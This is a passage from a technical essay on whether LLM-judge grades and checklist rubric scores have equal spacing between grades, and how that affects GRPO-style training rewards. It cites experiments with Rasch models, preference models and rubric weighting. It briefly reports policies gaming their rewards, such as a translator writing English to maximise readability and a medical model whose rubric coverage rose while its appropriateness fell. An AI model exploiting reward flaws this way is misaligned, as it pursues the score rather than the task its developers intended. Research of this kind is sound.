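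Random variation is harder to rule out. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness by making a model choose its most likely next token, but they report no test in which the judge graded the same responses twice on the same range, so we cannot tell how many of the grades would have moved anyway. Grades moved at almost the same rate on the four familiar ranges, although the finest whole-number step is 100 times smaller on one than on another, as we would expect if a certain share of borderline grades changed on every run. But on the range from 0.74 to 1.48, 24.0% of the grades moved, so noise at the level of the familiar ranges cannot explain all the movement.

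Grades differ between scales partly because the judge favours certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 points out of 100, whereas on the scale from 0 to 5 it gave the top grade in 78.9% of cases. As a result, 81.5% of the grades on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 differed, after conversion, by more than 10 points from those on a scale from 0 to 100.

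This figure is weaker evidence against an interval scale than it looks. If the judge treated 7.0 as the top of the range and 6.2 as the bottom, and spaced the other grades accordingly, every converted grade would be 0.8 times its proper value. Because this is an affine relabelling, GRPO would compute the same advantages. The conversion to a common scale assumes that the ends of every range stand for the same levels of quality, which an interval scale does not require.

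Telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one helped a great deal on mathematics problems. The share of grades that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. It fell only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts for which it is much less clear what a perfect answer is.

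A better test is whether the ratios between gaps stay the same when the range changes, and other results from Kim and colleagues let us check this. GPT-5-mini graded eight models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts on six ranges. The order of the models was the same on every range. The table shows the average converted grades of five of the models on three of the ranges.

| Model that wrote the answers | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
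|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.1 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3 | 42.4 | 33.8 |
| **Gap between second and third, divided by gap between first and second** | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The ratio in the last row should be the same in every column, but it doubles between the first column and the last. Each average covers 500 answers, so random variation in single grades should mostly cancel out. Over the full range of models, however, the grades behave much like an interval scale. A straight line predicts the eight averages in the last column from those in the first to within two points.

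The small gaps are the ones that matter for GRPO, because it compares a single model's responses to the same prompt. These responses usually differ much less in quality than the answers of a strong and a weak model.

Judges also differ in how much their grades move when the scale changes. Kim and colleagues had 17 models grade answers to science and mathematics questions on the scales from 0 to 5 and from 0.74 to 1.48. The share of grades that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It was 25.0% for GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their training judge.

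Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three ordinary ranges in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on all three, so the instructions did not force any judge to round. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each response gets the same grade on every range after conversion to a common scale. It falls as the differences between a response's grades on the three ranges, including random differences, grow relative to the differences between responses.

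The average correlation for six judges was 0.949 on a test of toxic language and 0.958 on moral dilemmas, but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B's correlation was 0.868 and Mistral-7B's was 0.479. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so random sampling lowers all these figures by an unknown amount. The correlation also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If they are all about equally good, as responses to one prompt are likely to be, a small inconsistency is enough to make it low.

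The range also affected how closely the judges agreed with people. Twelve graduate students graded 150 items on all three scales. The intraclass correlation between their average grades and the judges' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale, and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

### Estimating the thresholds: the Rasch model

Range changes test spacing indirectly. Statistical models can estimate the thresholds between grades, and the many-facet Rasch model does so by separating the influence of the judge from that of the thing it grades. Let $p_k$ be the probability that judge $j$ gives thing $n$ the grade $k$ on question $i$. The model holds that

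$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of grade $k$ against the grade just below it. On the right side:

- $\theta_n$ is the latent quality of the thing.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, which is high if few things earn a high grade on it.
- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the judge.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between grades $k-1$ and $k$.

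Raising latent quality by one unit multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring grades by 2.7, whatever the judge, question or pair of grades. This makes differences in quality comparable. The effects of quality, difficulty and severity are additive, much like those of accuracy and clarity in conjoint measurement.

Suppose a scale has three grades, with thresholds of −1 and 1. If difficulty and severity are both zero, something with a latent quality of zero gets grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. Swapping the thresholds, so that the step from 1 to 2 is at 1 and the step from 2 to 3 is at −1, changes the probabilities to 42%, 16% and 42%. The thresholds are now disordered, and grade 2 is not the most likely grade at any level of quality, because the quality would have to be both above 1 and below −1.

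Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted this model to ratings from nine language models. The language models rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions from a survey about hate speech, so $\theta$ measures how hateful a comment is. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sachdeva and Boudol placed the comments on one scale using only the language models' ratings and on another using only human ratings. The rank correlation between the comments' positions on the two scales was 0.916.

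The models' scale matched the human scale less well on the distances between questions than on their order. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one, relative to the other questions.

Four of the ten questions had well-ordered thresholds, including those about sentiment and respect. On two others, about insults and about whether a comment calls a group inferior, a single step was out of order. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no overall order. The nine models still agreed well with one another about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so judges can agree on their answers and still use a scale with badly uneven steps. The thresholds for the genocide question did not work for human raters either, so its five answers were merged into two.

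### What disordered thresholds show

Sachdeva and Boudol treat disordered thresholds as a fault in the rating scale and recommend merging the answers involved. David Andrich, whose 1978 model for ordered answers introduced these thresholds, has long taken the same view. Raymond Adams, Margaret Wu and Mark Wilson argued in 2012 that disordered thresholds do not show that the answers are in the wrong order.

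The mathematics supports Adams and his colleagues on this point. If we add up the model's equation over several steps, the log-odds of grade $k$ against any lower grade $m$ are

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_m} = (k-m)(\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j) - (\tau_{m+1} + \dots + \tau_k)$$

The first term rises with $\theta$ whatever the thresholds are, so a higher grade is always evidence of more of the latent quantity. Disordered thresholds mean that raters seldom choose a middle answer, which can happen for a harmless reason. For example, a comment either calls for mass killing or does not, so raters have little use for "neither agree nor disagree".

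The dispute is about the order of the grades, but GRPO depends on their spacing. Under the Rasch model, the average grade rises with latent quality at a rate equal to the variance of the grade. In the example with thresholds of −1 and 1, it rises by 0.42 points per unit at a latent quality of zero. Swapping the thresholds increases that rate to 0.84, so a given gap between two average grades near that point represents about half as much difference in quality. Disordered thresholds are therefore compatible with a sound ordinal scale, but they count against treating the steps as equal.

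### The graded response model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a different model, in which each threshold separates all the grades below it from all the grades above:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $Y_{pj}$ is the grade of response $j$ under version $p$ of the judging prompt, and $\theta_j$ is that response's latent quality. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving grade $k$ or higher. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ (not the severity in the Rasch model) determines how sharply the judge distinguishes responses on either side of a threshold.

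With a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, a response with a latent quality of 0.5 has a 95% chance of getting at least a 2, a 73% chance of at least a 3 and a 27% chance of a 4. Subtracting neighbouring values gives probabilities of 5%, 22%, 46% and 27% for grades 1 to 4.

A response cannot be more likely to get at least a 3 than at least a 2, so these thresholds are always in order. The model can show uneven spacing, but it would not show the disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

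Choi and colleagues fitted the model to the grades of seven judges under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They measured how much latent quality varied among responses with the same grade. For most combinations of judge and criterion, the trivial edits changed this variation by more than 10% of its average, and no judge stayed within 10% on every criterion.

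The number of grades also mattered. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, the share of variation that reflected quality rather than estimation error was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Using seven points did not consistently raise this share further across judges and criteria.

In the same study, the gap in latent quality between typical responses with the lowest and highest helpfulness grades was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the judges as for human raters. This suggests that the judges' grades have a different unit from the human raters' grades. An interval scale allows such a difference, and GRPO removes it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

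### Is the fitted scale an interval scale?

The latent scale is an interval scale only if the statistical model is right. Sachdeva and Boudol follow a tradition in which the data must fit the model. In this tradition, a poor fit means there is a problem with the questions, the judges or the concept, and the researcher should not simply switch to a more flexible model.

By that standard, their own data raise doubts. The Rasch model gives each judge one severity, which should apply to every question. To check this, the researchers fixed the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale and added a separate correction for each combination of judge and question. Of the 90 corrections, 30 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and most were less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called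 for violence. In a similar test for the group a comment targeted, 82 of 126 corrections were significant. A judge's severity therefore depends on the question and on the group the comment targets.

The order of the questions also affected the models' answers. When the survey began with the question about genocide and ended with the one about sentiment, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by almost half.

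Even if the model fit the grades perfectly, we would still have to choose the spacing of the scale, as Bond and Lang pointed out for happiness. If we replace every $\theta$ with $e^{\theta}$, do the same for difficulty, severity and thresholds, and rewrite the model with ratios in place of differences, it predicts exactly the same grades. But three equally spaced comments at 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which are not equally spaced. Log-odds are a convenient unit, but they measure how reliably a judge tells two things apart. As with Thurstone's scale and the two essays that differ by one spelling mistake, a difference can be easy to detect and still be worth very little.

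### Repeating the same grade

A noisy judge can still have an interval scale, but its noise affects training directly. Patel and colleagues measured this noise before they developed ODRPO. They used a small model to generate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The judge, Qwen3-30B, graded each response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1.

They summarized the results with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, which treats the 16 rounds of grading as 16 judges. With $m$ rounds and $n$ responses,

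$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that response $i$ receives over all the rounds and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. This version assumes no ties. If every round produces the same ranking, $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, it is close to 0.

The median $W$ was 0.614. With $m = 16$ rounds, this gives an average rank correlation between two rounds of $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, or 0.59. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a $W$ of at least 0.9. In extreme cases, the 16 grades for one response had a standard deviation of about 4.5, the maximum on this scale, because about half were very low and the rest very high.

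Even an excellent judge will rank two equally good responses at random, so a low $W$ does not always mean that the judge is careless. The average grades varied mainly from prompt to prompt, and the eight responses to one prompt often had similar averages. A low $W$ still matters for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group.

$W$ uses only ranks, so replacing the judge's grades with any other numbers in the same order would not change it, and it can't be used to measure spacing. Noise is also easier to reduce than uneven spacing. Single rounds correlate at 0.59, and by a standard formula for combining repeated measurements, averaging about seven rounds would raise the correlation between two such averages to 0.9. But averaging doesn't move the thresholds, and the average itself depends on the spacing between grades.

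### Comparing grades with human levels

A judge might rank responses correctly and still grade them far too strictly or too leniently. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tests for this using AI-written answers to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 1 meant that the answer needed complete rework and 7 meant that it was just good enough to use without edits. The paper compares 4,501 of these ratings with grades from 33 judge configurations, which differed in the model, the prompt or both.

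All 33 judges ordered pairs of answers better than chance, but not by much. The best judge agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs, with ties counted as half. A simple statistical model of word frequencies, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 64.3%. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between workers.

The judges differed widely in how high they graded. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 graded 3.23 points below the workers on average, while a fine-tuned judge that ordered pairs equally well graded more than a point above them.

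Lyu and Thompson illustrate the problem with a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge that grades them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The worker would accept three of the summaries and the judge none. In training, the consequences depend on the method:

- GRPO would compute the same advantages from both sets of numbers, because they differ only by a constant.
- Rejection sampling with a cut-off of 7 would keep three summaries on the worker's ratings and discard all five on the judge's grades.
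- MaxRL would give the best summary an advantage of 0.29 on the worker's ratings and 0.67 on the judge's grades.

A wrong level is therefore not evidence against an interval scale. The researchers also say they do not claim that the workers' nine-point scale has interval properties. The average difference of 3.23 points depends on the steps being equal, but the share of acceptable answers depends only on the cut-off at 7.

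For each judge, they also fitted the relabelling of grades that best predicted the workers' ratings, requiring only that a higher grade never receive a lower value. This almost eliminated the average error, yet even the best judge's relabelled grades explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Uneven spacing therefore cannot be the main problem, because the predictions were still poor with the best-fitting spacing.

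How a judge is asked for grades can also change what the gaps between them mean. Lyu and Thompson had one fine-tuned model grade about five answers to a task together instead of one at a time, and added worked examples to the prompt. Agreement on pairs rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between the judge's and the workers' average grades for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. An answer's rank within its set accounted for 90.1% of the variation in grades within sets, up from 69.4%. Because the new grades were close to ranks and held little information about how good one set was compared with another, they suit GOPO better than Dr. GRPO.

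### Averaging the judge's own uncertainty

There is also a practical argument for treating grades as numbers: it often works. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade. The usual practice is to take the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with the average,

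$$\bar{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of grade $k$. They used four judges, grades from 1 to 9 and two collections of response pairs for which people had already chosen the better response. With pointwise judging, the average identified the better response more accurately in 33 of 40 comparisons, did worse in six and tied in one. Counting pairwise methods as well, it did better in 92 of 120.

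The average treats the steps between grades as equal, but its success doesn't show that they are, because most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Suppose a judge gives response A a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and response B the same grades with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%. The most likely grade is 7 for both, while the averages are 7.3 and 6.7. A would have the higher average under any renumbering that kept the grades in order, because A is more likely than B to get at least a 7, and more likely to get an 8.

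On one of the two collections, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied for 17% of pairs, and the average grade picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking these ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points that GPT-4o gained. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained.

Wang and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the order of the grades. It compares the chance that a random grade for A is higher than one for B with the chance that it is lower.

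| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Needs equal steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | 84.0% | 72.2% | no |
| Average grade | 88.0% | 79.3% | yes |
| Chance of a higher grade | 87.8% | 78.9% | no |

The two methods that use the whole distribution are almost equally accurate, so a judge's probabilities contain useful information about order even if its grades are unevenly spaced.

The benefit depends on whether the judge writes a short explanation before grading. When it does, its probabilities concentrate on fewer grades, which leaves the average with less information. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

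For GRPO, averaging would give the policy something to learn from when every response in a group has the same most likely grade, but it would also make the spacing between grades more important. Four responses with average grades of 6.97, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 get the same advantages as four with grades of 3, 6, 7 and 8, because GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread. Differences of a few hundredths of a point then determine which responses training encourages, and by how much.

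## Adding up checklist criteria

A checklist seems to avoid the problem of uneven gaps between grades, because the judge only decides whether a response meets each criterion. For a single criterion, it does. If we label failure $a$ and success $b$, with $b > a$, these labels are an affine relabelling of 0 and 1:

$$x' = (b-a)\,x + a$$

With a single pass/fail criterion, GRPO computes the same advantages whether a pass is worth 1 or 100, because there is only one gap between scores. Once the program adds up two or more criteria, there are several gaps, and the weights set their relative sizes.

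### Weights as exchange rates

A medical rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points for each of three style criteria. A response that meets all three style criteria but gives the wrong dose earns 6 points, and it beats a response that gives the right dose but meets none of the style criteria, which earns 5. If each style criterion is worth 1 point instead and the judge's verdicts stay the same, the response with the right dose wins by 5 to 3.

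The weights set how much each criterion counts relative to the others, so changing them can change even the order of the responses. Best-of-n selection needs only that order, but it can still pick a different response when the weights change. Two responses keep the same order under all positive weights only if one meets every criterion that the other meets and at least one more.

The table shows the points for a group of four responses, with their GRPO advantages in brackets. In the last column, the dose is mandatory, so a response that omits it gets zero points.

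| Response has | Style points worth 2 | Style points worth 1 | Style points worth 2, dose mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose and good style | 11 (1.41) | 8 (1.37) | 11 (1.55) |
| Right dose only | 5 (−0.13) | 5 (0.34) | 5 (0.22) |
| Good style only | 6 (0.13) | 3 (−0.34) | 0 (−0.88) |
| Neither | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.37) | 0 (−0.88) |

In the first column, training encourages the response with good style and the wrong dose, and discourages the one with the right dose.

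Designers usually set the relative weights of criteria by judgement. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria with weights based on the opinions of finance experts. When all the criteria apply, the right file extension is worth 0.08% of the score and an accurate final calculation 10.36%, so the calculation counts about 130 times as much as the extension. Experts may be able to defend that ratio, but no one could confirm it from the judge's verdicts.

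Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested three ways of weighting the same criteria. With GPT-4o as the judge and equal weights, the better response had the higher summed score in 70.0% of 350 difficult pairs. Weights chosen by a language model raised this to 72.4%, and weights that corrected for overlap between criteria raised it to 73.3%. On about 10,000 pairs with human preferences, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%. Most pairs evidently had the same winner under all three weightings, but these tests don't measure whether the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful.

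The length of the checklist also affects how much each criterion counts. Most checklist rewards divide by the total weight, so a perfect response scores 1. With equal weights, one criterion adds 0.25 on a four-item checklist and 0.05 on a twenty-item one. If one response in a group of four meets one more criterion than the other three, Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.19 with the short checklist and 0.04 with the long one. GRPO gives it 1.73 in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation.

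Dividing by the total weight assumes that a perfect answer is worth the same on every prompt. Without the division, each criterion would carry the same reward across prompts, so a prompt with twenty criteria would offer five times as much reward as a prompt with four. Gunjal and colleagues ask for 7 to 20 criteria depending on how complex the question is, so dividing can make a criterion worth almost three times as much on one prompt as on another.

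### Criteria that depend on one another

Adding up criterion scores means assuming that meeting a criterion adds the same value whatever else the response does. This is the independence condition of conjoint measurement, applied to factors with only two levels. The bicarbonate rubric violates it because calculating 780 mEq helps a reader if the response also says to give only 150, but without that warning it could lead to an overdose. Response A recommended the full dose and still earned about a third of the available reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by having a program combine the judge's scores using a graph of the dependencies among a prompt's criteria.

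Independence of value is different from statistical independence. Two criteria can add value separately even if the same responses tend to meet both. The trouble comes when they check the same thing, because the sum then counts it twice. Shen and colleagues compare this to a doctor who treats two blood tests for inflammation as separate pieces of evidence. Their correction gives the criteria the weights

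$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If two criteria with a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of 0.8, each gets a weight of 0.75, while an unrelated third criterion with the same spread keeps a weight of 1. This makes sense if each criterion is a noisy vote on which response is better, which is how Shen and colleagues model it. But if accuracy and clarity are both valuable and merely tend to occur together, the correction undervalues them.

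Some designers override the sum when a response falls short on essential criteria. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, the program scores a response by the weighted share of criteria it meets, but gives it zero if it misses any mandatory requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two.

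Using a veto means assuming that no other merit can make up for the failure and that all failing responses are equally bad. In the last column of the table above, for example, good style earns nothing without the right dose. If every response in a group fails, that prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO.

Another option is to multiply the criteria's scores. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on decisions with several criteria, contrasts the weighted sum with the weighted product $\prod_j r_j^{w_j}$, in which a single zero makes the total zero. A product doesn't need a common unit, since doubling all the scores on one criterion multiplies every response's total by the same factor. But it does need a meaningful zero. With equal weights and grades from 1 to 10, a response with grades of 1 and 9 beats one with 2 and 4, by 9 to 8. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same grades would be 0 and 8 against 1 and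 3, and the second response would win by 3 to 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests these choices in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with GRPO, varying how they combined the criteria but not the wording. They measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each test case, and appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria not used in training. The trained models' figures are averages of three runs.

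| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The researchers attribute the problem to the sum, which rewards each criterion separately, however easy it is to meet. Suppose a response has a 0.9 probability of meeting each of two easy criteria and a 0.2 probability of meeting a hard one. With equal weights that sum to 1, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the average reward. If the response instead earns a reward of 1 only when it meets all three criteria, and the criteria are independent, the same increase adds 0.081 for the hard criterion and only 0.018 for an easy one.

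Edits to the untrained model's answers partly support this explanation. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but slightly lowered the reward for complete groups. However, deleting the key recommendation lowered both rewards by less than one point.

Length does not explain the collapse. The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one, but answers that were 42% shorter still scored 27.1 for appropriateness. In a comparison across four subjects, summing the criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Every medical reward in the table left the model's answers less appropriate than before training, so changing the aggregation recovered only part of the loss.

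### Better scaling or better information?

Gunjal and colleagues' results are the best-known evidence for rubric rewards. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, compared several rewards with the same policy and judge. They tested the medical models on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote the prompt-specific rubrics in the table.

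| Reward | Extra information for the judge | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade from 1 to 10 | none | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Overall grade from 1 to 10 | reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Sum of generic criteria, equal weights | none about the prompt | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Sum of prompt-specific criteria | rubric | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Overall grade after weighing the criteria | rubric | 0.319 | 0.366 |

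Training with the best medical reward produced a HealthBench score 28% higher than training with plain grades. Each rubric in that reward drew on the reference answer, so the judge had information about what a good answer to that question should contain. An overall grade based on the reference answer did almost as well without any checklist, while a checklist of generic criteria did no better than plain grades. The gain therefore came mostly from information specific to each prompt.

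The last two rows use the same rubric, and the policy trained on the sum scores lower. It also scored lower on both tests with rubrics from another model, o3-mini, with 0.256 against 0.311 on HealthBench and 0.333 against 0.386 on GPQA Diamond. The HealthBench comparison is more informative because the GPQA Diamond results varied more between test runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.05. HealthBench itself adds up weighted criteria, which if anything should favour a policy trained on a sum.

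*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same advantage for an overall grade. A judge that reads the whole checklist can notice that a correct calculation is useless without a safe dose, which fixed weights cannot express. But the gaps between its grades from 1 to 10 are unexplained, which is the problem a checklist was supposed to remove. Better training results show that those gaps did less harm than the designers' weights, but not that they are right.

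When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the rubrics that the judge weighed, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Apparently the judge either did not need the labels or did not use them well.

### Partial credit and uncertain verdicts

Many criteria can be partially satisfied. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes research reports. Its judge at first chose between "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong judges agreed less with one another and with human experts about "partially satisfied" than about the other two verdicts.

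StepFun therefore merged the categories. A partially satisfied desirable feature now gets no credit, and a partial fault gets the full penalty. This removes an unreliable distinction, but it is still a choice of spacing, since the step between "not satisfied" and "partially satisfied" shrinks from half a criterion to zero.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar pattern in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label in 87% of cases on factual accuracy, a pass/fail criterion, but in only 38% to 58% on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level of the reference in 85% to 93% of cases. Exact agreement is easier with two options than with several, and Rao and Callison-Burch caution against concluding from a single pass/fail criterion that such criteria are more reliable in general.

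A yes-or-no criterion may not affect the reward in proportion to the weight its designer chose, because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the judge passes 95% of the responses that meet a criterion and 5% of those that don't. Meeting that criterion raises the average verdict by 0.9. If the judge passes 70% and 40% of the same two groups on a vaguer criterion, meeting it raises the average by only 0.3. With equal weights, the clear criterion has three times as much influence on the expected reward.

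*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) calls this difference a criterion's reward gain. For pass/fail verdicts from the small model Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some developers replace the verdict with the judge's confidence in "yes" over "no". This breaks ties, but the gaps between scores then depend on the judge's confidence, which varies from criterion to criterion.

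Fan and colleagues used true labels to rescale each criterion to the same gain, expecting more accurate rankings. With confidence scores, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Giving all criteria equal influence can therefore make rankings less accurate, even when the correct ranking is just a count of the criteria met.

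### Standardizing each criterion separately

Ichihara and colleagues show what can happen when the score with the largest spread dominates a sum. They trained a small model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the model reached a readability score of 0.99 by writing simple English instead of Japanese.

Their method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea with weights and then standardize the totals across the whole training batch. Before that last step, the advantage of response $i$ is

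$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \operatorname{mean}_k}{\operatorname{std}_k}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is its score on criterion $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores on that criterion. Any affine relabelling of a criterion's scores now leaves the advantages unchanged, so a readability score from 0 to 100 no longer outweighs an accuracy score from 0 to 1 merely because its numbers are larger. The method also keeps some information that GRPO loses. If one of two responses meets no criteria, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 1 whether it meets one criterion or two. Standardizing separately gives it 1 or 2.

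But the chosen weights are no longer the exchange rates between criteria. If a share $p$ of the group meets a pass/fail criterion, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and meeting the criterion is worth

$$\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The earlier rubric gives 5 points for the right dose and 1 for each of three style criteria. In one group of 16 responses, eight have only the right dose, one meets only the three style criteria, and seven meet none. Dividing each criterion's points by its standard deviation in the group makes the dose worth 5/0.5 = 10 and each style criterion worth 1/0.242 = 4.13. The response with good style then gets an advantage of 6.6 and those with the right dose get 4.2, although the designer's weights favor the dose by 5 to 3. If more responses had good style, the order would change back. The relative weight of the criteria depends on how often the current policy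 meets each one, so it changes from prompt to prompt and during training.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the reward weights often has little effect on the policy. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by no more than 1.3 percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. They attribute this to the model learning the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

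To fix this, they gave the length reward only for correct answers, which works like a veto. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as they intended.

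## Grades, comparisons and stated strength of preference

The gaps between a judge's grades depend on how the judge uses the numbers, and those between checklist totals depend on the designer's weights. A judge can also choose between two responses, or state how much better one is. Grades, choices and stated strengths of preference can each measure something different, even when the judge answers carefully.

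| Question for the judge | What the answers can show | What sets the unit |
|---|---|---|
| What grade does this response deserve? | order, and distances if the grades are evenly spaced | the judge's use of the grades |
| Which of these two is better? (asked once) | order | nothing |
| Which of these two is better? (asked many times) | distances, if the judge's errors follow a known pattern | how often the judge contradicts itself |
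| Is it slightly better or much better? | which gaps are larger | the boundaries between the answers, and the judge's inconsistency |
| How much would you pay for the improvement? | distances, if value is proportional to the amount | money |

### Turning choices into distances

Developers usually turn choices into rewards with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a reward $r$, and the probability that the judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

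$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

The gap is therefore the log-odds of A being preferred. A win rate of 50% means no gap, 73% a gap of 1, 88% a gap of 2 and 95% a gap of 3. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind the formula: each response has a fixed value, each annotator perceives it with some error, and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by letting the difference in quality vary around the gap with a logistic distribution. Thurstone's law of comparative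 judgment rests on the same idea but uses a normal curve.

The unit of the scale is the judge's inconsistency. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the rewards by a temperature $\tau$, which is higher for a less consistent chooser:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/\tau}}$$

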